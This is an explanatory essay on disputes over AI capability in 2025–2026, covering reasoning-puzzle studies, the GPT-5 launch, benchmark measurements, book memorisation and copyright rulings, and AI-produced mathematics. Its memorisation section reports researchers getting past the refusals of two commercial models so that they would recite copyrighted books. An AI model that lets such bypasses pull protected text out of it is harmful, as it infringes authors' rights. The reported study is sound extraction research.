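VentureBeat quoted Ruben Hassid, who sells an AI tool for writing LinkedIn posts, as saying that "Apple just proved" that such models "don't actually reason at all". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, titled his post *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* He argued that neural networks cope with problems like those in their training data but fail on others, and that it was embarrassing to fail at a puzzle that first-year students program a computer to solve. According to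 Tsai (2025), more than 150,000 people read the post, and the *Guardian* ran an adaptation whose headline mentioned "puzzles a child can do".

Marcus was more careful than that headline. He conceded that many people also fail with eight discs and expected LLMs to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison thought the paper got more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who already considered LLMs "over-hyped junk".

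### Why the length of the answer mattered

Alex Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He says the model Claude Opus wrote most of it. He argued that the models had run out of room for the answer, and that this showed little about their reasoning. The third column below uses his allowance of ten tokens per move. The last column is calculated for a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

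| Discs | Moves | Tokens in the answer | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically none |

A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves enough room for a 12-disc answer but not a 15-disc one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the stacks above 12 discs when they revised their paper. But the models had already failed at eight or nine discs, where the answers fit within the limit. Lawsen's first version had put the limit at about seven discs because he assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning. That would have explained the failures. After readers corrected him, he relied instead on the claim that models cut long answers short. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

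Answers are sometimes cut short, but that can't be the main explanation. With eight discs, the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255, so their answers were already wrong before any cutoff.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Tsai quotes the developer Colin Cornaby joking that this works great "if you remove the reasoning from the reasoning test". Cornaby has a point, since the program is in many textbooks and a model may remember it. But carrying out a thousand near-identical steps by hand tests accuracy more than insight.

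The last column of the table shows how much depends on accuracy. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it gets *n* moves right with probability *p*ⁿ, which drops steeply as *n* grows even though the model's method hasn't changed. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) finds this formula too crude and derives a better one. In this account, small errors build up in the mechanism that picks out the relevant earlier text, until the model chooses a wrong token. The new formula has two adjustable numbers, roughly the amount of noise per token and the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. It predicts that accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then falls.

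They compared it with the results of about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, and it fitted most of them well, though it failed completely in one case. Raju and Netrapalli offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning "collapses". (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models they tested.)

If small slips cause the failures, checking each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes how language models solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers requested each move separately and repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If a model is right with probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). With a required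 lead of four votes, a model that is right 99% of the time would then make about one mistake in 96 million moves. Small models without long reasoning were enough. However, people had divided the task into steps, so the result shows that slips in carrying out a plan can be corrected, but not that the models could have made the plan.

A replication produced less favourable results for the models. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight discs.

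They also repeated the most embarrassing part of Apple's study, its River Crossing results. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The first version of Apple's study included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. Lawsen's objection is decisive. Shojaee and colleagues now report only smaller cases, and reply that most of their models failed from three pairs onwards, although three pairs can cross in 11 trips.

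That is true of the models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, and with a boat for four it could take 100 pairs across. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Marcus wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that Apple's conclusions still looked "basically correct". The failures were real, but the paper's critics had shown that they had several causes, including the test itself.

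### The launch of GPT-5

People had been waiting for GPT-5 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Altman raised expectations further at the launch by comparing GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert (Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*).

GPT-5 was a set of models, with software that chose which one answered. Altman said the day after the launch that this software had broken down for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem much dumber. In one of OpenAI's charts, the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* mentions the misleading graphs, and also gives scores on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that require inferring the rule behind a visual puzzle. GPT-5 scored 65.7% on the first version and 9.9% on the second. Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, scored 66.7% and 16%.

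Users complained about the writing too. One, quoted by Calcalist, said it was like asking a maths professor to be Emily Dickinson. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the same outlet that the improvements were "much more marginal" than he had expected. Within days The Conversation (2025) asked whether AI had plateaued, and the *New Yorker* ran a column by the computer scientist Cal Newport, *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, under a line describing GPT-5 as the latest product to suggest that progress had stalled.

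Newport begins with a serious reason to expect progress to stall. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly but slowly as its developers use more computing power. Each doubling cuts the error by only about 3%. If developers had no other way to improve a model, each further gain would require far more computing power than the last.

### The 95% figure

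On 18 August, Estrada (2025) reported in *Fortune* that about 5% of companies' AI pilots achieved rapid revenue growth and that most of the rest had stalled. Her source was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), published in July by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. Many people retold this finding as "95% of AI projects fail".

PPC Land describes the method. The NANDA researchers examined more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people from 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. Executives who attend conferences are not a random sample of business, and companies that publicise their AI projects aren't either. (Estrada gives the number of interviews as 150.)

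It isn't clear what the 95% is a percentage of. MIT NANDA's summary claims that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return". But *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail* (Virtualization Review, 2025) quotes a passage about pilots, which says that 5% are making millions while most have "no measurable P&L impact", meaning no effect anyone could find in the accounts. Counting organisations and counting pilots can give different results, because a company can run ten pilots and profit from one. A pilot may also have an effect that nobody measured. The researchers found that 60% of organisations had evaluated a specialised AI tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into regular use. On those figures, about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded in putting a tool into regular use.

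The same research found that employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbots for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription, according to Fortune (2025). Formal pilots would not have captured any gains from this personal use. The NANDA researchers blamed the failures on tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to how a company works. That criticism is plausible for the products of early 2025, but NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, which were part of the remedy it proposed.

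### How one launch became a verdict on the whole field

The name "GPT-5" raised expectations, which contributed a good deal to the claim that AI had stopped improving. The computer scientist John Licato told the magazine Puck, in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), that the model would be better than its predecessors but would fall short of what people expected from "the big version number", and he thought it deserved to be called GPT-4.2.

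People expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but OpenAI had already released much of the improvement under other names. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 and 142.3 for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. GPT-5 scored 150. About two thirds of the gain since GPT-4 had therefore been available for eight months when GPT-5 came out, and users compared it with the models they had been using the week before.

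People also took OpenAI to represent the whole industry. Marcus reported that on Polymarket, a betting site, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour on the evening of the launch. He rightly cited this as a sign that OpenAI had lost credibility. But when OpenAI's chance of having the best model falls, some rival's chance rises, so the drop was no evidence either way about whether AI in general was stalling.

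Finally, the disappointment fitted an explanation Marcus had been giving for years, and the MIT figure, published 11 days later, put a number on it. Futurism's *Long Way to The Top*, which said GPT-5 had landed with "a wet thud", repeated Marcus's remark that he didn't hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful to them. By then the argument had moved from what a model could do to what its buyers earned from it. The entrepreneur Louis Rosenberg soon called the belief that AI had stalled "denialism".

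### What later measurements found

A month after the launch, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explained in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* why progress can look slower than it is. Suppose again that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and that one mistake ruins the task. The length of task it completes with probability *s* is then

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. A test made of short questions would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the model could now do tasks ten times as long.

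They then measured this by giving models a list of words with a number for each, telling them which words to look up, and asking them to keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps in one go, whereas R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5, which had been cited as proof of a stall, reached more than 2,100. The task is narrow, and the steps in real work vary in difficulty. Models without reasoning also became less accurate after seeing their own earlier mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

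METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses more realistic tasks, mostly in software. It measures the length of each task by how long skilled people take, then estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent figures by up to 20%. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails about half of tasks that long, so people can't rely on it to do two days' work unsupervised.

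On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5, which had come out 13 months earlier. From o1 to GPT-5, scores had risen by 11 or 12 points a year, a little slower than the average of about 14 since September 2024. People who sensed a slowdown may have noticed this small, temporary drop in pace.

Two harder tests changed faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The comparison is imperfect, because Epoch, which runs the test, had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the questions. (Solving a problem that has a known answer is different from discovering new mathematics.)

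ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI system plays small games without being told the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games, but no leading model scored above 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long records of play. Both scores are for one model on one day, and the lower one is fairer to compare with other companies' models. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI had stopped improving in 2025.

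Newport may well have been right to suspect that simply making models bigger and training them on more text was yielding smaller gains, but that is a narrower claim than saying AI had stopped improving. Developers got much of the later improvement by training with rewards and letting models reason for longer, and the gap between DeepSeek's two models shows how much these methods could add.

### What still favours the sceptics

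Newer models still fail at long puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. The best, GPT-5 Pro, solved about 80% of the puzzles, but every model failed at the hardest levels of several kinds, and only two managed even the easiest sudoku. Utsho and colleagues interpret an abrupt drop in success as a sign that a model matches patterns instead of reasoning. But they also point out that a small chance of error on each move multiplies into a sharp collapse over many moves, which undermines their interpretation because a model that does reason would show the same drop.

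There is reason to doubt the benchmarks as well. OpenAI examined part of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and abandoned it in February 2026. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. Of the 138 often-failed problems in the audit, at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. It is hard to say how far the two errors cancel out.

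The sceptics' best evidence is about AI's effects. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, far more large firms were expanding their use of agents than a year earlier, yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profit hadn't changed. Only about a fifth of American firms use AI. That share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

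Even in programming, where AI is strongest, much of the extra work doesn't reach customers. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

### "AI as Normal Technology"

AI can improve rapidly on tests while profits stay flat, because better test results don't necessarily raise profits quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that they wouldn't in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, before any of the three events. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will take decades to adopt AI and that people can stay in control of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

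Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, and both from adoption, which is slow because workers have to learn new habits and organisations have to change their rules. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also doubt that AI's exam results predict much about how well it can do a job, because lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

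This position is quite different from the claim of a stall. A reader who holds this view can accept every measurement above and still expect offices to change slowly. It also explains McKinsey's results better than the idea that the models don't work, which would not explain the rising use of agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view has other weaknesses. A company that wants to use an LLM doesn't have to rebuild a factory, and if agents learn to fit into existing offices, adoption could speed up a great deal. And because they expect the change to take decades, a few years of flat profits would be consistent with both their view and the view that AI will never be worth much to most firms.

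The argument from slow adoption is weakest when applied to deliberate misuse. A hospital has to satisfy lawyers, insurers and doctors before it gives an AI agent access to its records, but a criminal can use one to try to break into them without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI to find the same weaknesses first, and that governments should focus on making such attacks less damaging instead of trying to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly hospitals repair their software, and the slowness that delays adoption could delay those repairs too.

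## Copied or new: memorised books and the Erdős problems

Someone can accept that AI keeps getting better at tests and still think it only recycles what people have made. This charge combines two claims, that AI companies took other people's work without consent and that the output contains nothing new. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, made both in March 2023, weeks before it went on strike, when it wrote that AI software "does not create anything" and that plagiarism is a feature of the process.

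Either part can be true without the other. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA with the help of X-ray data that Rosalind Franklin hadn't agreed to give them, but their discovery was still new. A student who paraphrases a textbook with the author's permission hasn't stolen anything, but hasn't discovered anything either. So we can't tell what a model can do from how a company got its training data, and we can't excuse taking a book because the model produced a brilliant result.

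### How much of a book a model can recite

A model can learn to recite a passage that appears many times in its training data. Researchers call this memorisation.

For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models for memorised text in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

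| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the results aren't a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but even its 4% comes to about 3,200 words.

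*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their runs recovered 10% or less, even though an earlier study had found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of these books heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and no model could continue it. The recited text therefore came from training, because a model could not guess 9,000 words of a novel in order.

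A model is too small to consist mostly of such copies. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The model's 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes, roughly a four-hundredth as much, and no known method compresses ordinary text that far without losing most of it. The model has room for the books that the internet repeats most often, but it can keep only patterns from nearly everything else.

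Some output falls between a copy and something new. GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage from *A Game of Thrones* long enough for Ahmed and colleagues to count as extraction, but its continuation still included Ser Waymar Royce, the pale figures that come out of the trees at him, and his death in the snow. Most readers would probably call this fan fiction. Its legal status isn't simple either, because copyright protects an author's expression and not the ideas behind it, but can also cover characters.

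### What the courts have decided

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", especially when the copier uses the material for a different purpose. In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied this rule to LLMs within days of each other.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that schools teach children to write well. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. But the company had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a library, which he ruled was not fair use. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The payment was for how Anthropic got the books, though people often cite it as proof that training on books is theft.

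In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the thirteen authors who sued had produced little evidence that Meta's models hurt the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since a model could flood the market with competing works. This argument only works if AI writes well enough, or cheaply enough, for readers to accept its books as substitutes.

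According to Ahmed and colleagues, neither group of authors had compelling evidence that the models could output real copies of their books. Extraction studies now provide such evidence for some famous books. A court would still have to decide who is responsible for a copy that appears only after a user has bypassed the safeguards.

When GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI, it could show that ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in answer to simple requests. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that both the lyrics in the answers and the memorised lyrics in the model's weights were infringing copies. OpenAI appealed. A week before that ruling, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image generator's weights weren't an infringing copy, because they didn't store Getty's pictures. The two courts applied different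 laws to different systems, but together their rulings suggest that a lot may depend on whether a claimant can get the work back out of the model.

### Why "plagiarism machine" and "slop" appeal to writers and artists

In 2023 *The Atlantic* let writers search for their names in Books3, a collection of more than 180,000 pirated books that companies had used to train AI. Many found years of their work there. Nobody had asked or paid them, and the companies were now selling a product that could write a passable imitation. The phrase "plagiarism machine" sums up this grievance and, unlike "fair use", makes clear who wronged whom.

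The phrase also covers more than the law does. Plagiarism means passing off someone else's work as your own, which wrongs the author even when it breaks no law. An illustrator whose style a generator imitates usually has no copyright claim, because copyright doesn't protect style, but she may still feel robbed.

"Slop" is a complaint about poor content made in bulk with AI. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster chose the term as its word of the year for 2025. Slop takes seconds to make and much longer to read, so the burden falls on readers. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, stopped taking submissions for a while in February 2023 because machine-written stories were making it hard to find the ones written by people.

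Both words fairly describe things that happened, but they mislead when used to predict what AI can't do. The bad stories in *Clarkesworld*'s inbox came from people who wanted quick money and spent a minute or two on each. Those stories are poor evidence about what a model produces when its developers let it work on one problem for a day. Memorisation doesn't rule out ability either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recite *1984*, and it could also write working code for projects that didn't exist when Anthropic trained it.

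Mathematics gives a better test of whether something is new than short stories do. Mathematicians can often say exactly which results nobody had proved before a given date, while the originality of a story is largely a matter of taste.

### The ten "solved" problems of October 2025

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who left many hundreds of questions, some famous and some that hardly anyone noticed. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website and marks each as solved or open.

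In October 2025 OpenAI researchers were using GPT-5 on the list. One of them, Mark Sellke, wrote that it had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

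Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing", and LeCun mocked OpenAI for believing its own hype. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* points to the ambiguity of "found solutions", which can mean either looking up an answer or working it out.

The literature search was still useful. The papers were hard to find because mathematicians in different fields use different words for the same thing, and the mathematician Terence Tao considered such searches the most immediate use of AI in his subject. But Weil had claimed new mathematics, and there was none. Anyone who remembered this had good reason to ask of every later announcement whether the answer had already been published.

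### The proofs of 2026

AI systems did begin to solve open Erdős problems in the following months. Most of the first problems they solved were minor. Bloom says in *FrontierMath Erdős*, written with Adamczewski, that many were obscure questions that people had forgotten until his website listed them, and that small changes to well-known techniques were enough to answer them.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a well-known and difficult Erdős problem. The task is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that a suitably scaled square grid is about as good as any arrangement, which would mean that the maximum number of such pairs grows only a little faster than *n*. Generations of mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in 18 pages. Bloom, who had corrected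 Weil seven months before, describes this and two other AI solutions as "a watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research.

On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns when polynomial formulas can be undone by other polynomial formulas. The counterexample is explicit, so anyone who knows the algebra can check it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described ten more results, found by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. The company put the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000 at its usual prices. People then wrote the papers with the model's help.

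In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao listed what such announcements leave out. Companies report successes and not failures, so the success rate is unknown. They often don't disclose what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians guided the model. It is also often unclear how much of a solution already existed in papers the model was trained on.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to meet these objections. From 652 open problems, Bloom chose 68 (strictly, 68 statements from 65 problems) that he thought both difficult and interesting. No solution to any of them was known in August 2026, so a model couldn't have memorised one. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without human help or internet access, and was limited to 72 hours and $300 of computing. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

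Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, reports the test results for five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more with bigger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000, but these don't count towards its score.

One of the extra three, the first problem on Bloom's list, is to find how small the largest of *n* whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet this condition, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for some fixed *c* > 0 the largest number is always at least *c* · 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of its four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384. The largest number can therefore be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ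 as you like.

Two out of 68 is a low score, and it is good evidence against the claim that AI can now settle any open question it is given. But a single proof that nobody had before is enough to refute the claim that AI output contains nothing new.

The low score may also understate the models' mathematical knowledge. A paper can cite a deep theorem in one line, but a Lean proof has to prove the theorem too if it isn't yet in the library. The 18-page disproof about points on a plane took 1.2 million lines when people later translated it into Lean.

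Such proofs often only recombine known techniques, as a sceptic can still object, and Adamczewski and Bloom admit that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. But a great deal of published mathematics also recombines known techniques, so anyone who refuses to call these proofs new would have to say the same of much of what people have proved.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

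On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, produced by a model it hadn't released. They cover 372 groups of related results, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI posted results for about one problem in eleven. Tao had asked for this kind of denominator, although OpenAI chose which results were worth posting. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve too.

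Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error and that the other two depended on it. The company also revised fourteen others. OpenAI says its own audit caught the mistake, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

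By late November, according to the same report, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expected most of the rest to turn out correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, went through thirty manuscripts in his field soon after the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven of them relevant and that only one had a Lean proof.

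News reports weren't always accurate about whether mathematicians had confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said a new advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had consulted the group about how to release the papers, but that the group hadn't endorsed the findings.

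By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, all of which were open in August. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits OpenAI's October release with many of these solutions. An expert had picked the problems in public before the release, so OpenAI couldn't have chosen them to suit its answers.

Mathematicians made the same complaint as *Clarkesworld*'s editors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and couldn't understand the paper. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Hector Pasten,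 in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. A campaigning group, the Association for Human Mathematics, called the release a display of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

The word "slop" describes what a paper is like to read, so it can be fair even when the paper's theorem is true and new.

### When somebody else may have had it first

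In two disputes of September 2026, scientists accused AI companies of taking work and passing it off as a discovery. In the first, OpenAI announced on 8 September that a model had solved a case of the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on it and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. More than 8,000 people signed a statement that complained, among other things, that OpenAI hadn't taken the time to cite earlier work properly.

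The second was about biology. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd repeating pattern in the DNA of bacteria. Anthropic's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a huge database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Shares in gene-editing companies fell after the news.

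Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding." The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

Anthropic's agents may have found the pattern independently, since more than one group could search the DNA sequences that contained it. Or something from the Copenhagen group's conversations may have reached the model. The similarity of the findings fits both explanations. Only Anthropic can trace what information had reached its model, and it is a party to the dispute.

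The agents weren't first, but if they did find the enzyme system independently, the search was still impressive, because Anthropic says such an analysis takes an experienced scientist weeks or months. The discovery is still at an early stage. Anthropic doesn't know what the system does, and no journal has reviewed the work. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but noted that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

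### What counts as new, and who can certify it

A result is new only if it is correct and nobody had it before, whether they published it, kept it to themselves or shared it in a chat with the model. A new result may still rest on an old idea, and experts may take years to agree on whether it does.

Lean can settle whether a proof is correct, but only for the exact statement that someone typed in. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that this version didn't match the argument in the paper. Lean therefore never checked the argument that the paper's readers see. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

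A Lean proof can also be sound but prove less than the company announcing it claims. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense, and called this part of another Millennium Problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of hype in his field, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the problem's official description rules out existence proofs of this weak kind unless they come with further properties, which OpenAI hadn't established. He doesn't dispute the Lean code, but he thinks OpenAI exaggerated what it proves, and a computer can't catch that sort of exaggeration.

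People who know the field, like Bloom in October 2025, have to judge whether anyone had a result before. When the earlier work is unpublished, even they may not know, so the company has to open its records. Sutherland went further, telling Scientific American that until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat its results, people should treat any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified.

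Judging the ideas takes the most labour. First Proof tests AI on research problems whose authors have kept the solutions private. In its second round, thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions for correctness, novelty and clarity, without knowing who or what had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. At the same ratio, OpenAI's October release would need about 550 referees, and perhaps only a handful of people in the world could judge many of its problems.

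## The 2026 dispute over whether the left dismisses AI

Many people who call AI a parrot, a con or a plagiarism machine are on the political left. In early 2026 several writers argued that this was not a coincidence, and that the left was refusing to look at what AI could do. Others answered that the left was doing more about AI than anyone else. By "the left", both sides mainly meant American socialists and progressives, but the accusers had in mind magazine writers and academics, and the defenders unions and campaigners.

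### The label "AI denialism"

The dispute began with a complaint about the public in general. Around the start of December 2025, Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, published an essay called "The rise of AI denialism" on Big Think. He asked why so many people believed that AI was stalling, its output was slop and the boom was a bubble. His answer, as quoted by the forum user C C (2025) in *The rise of AI denialism*, was that society is entering denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon lose "cognitive supremacy" to machines.

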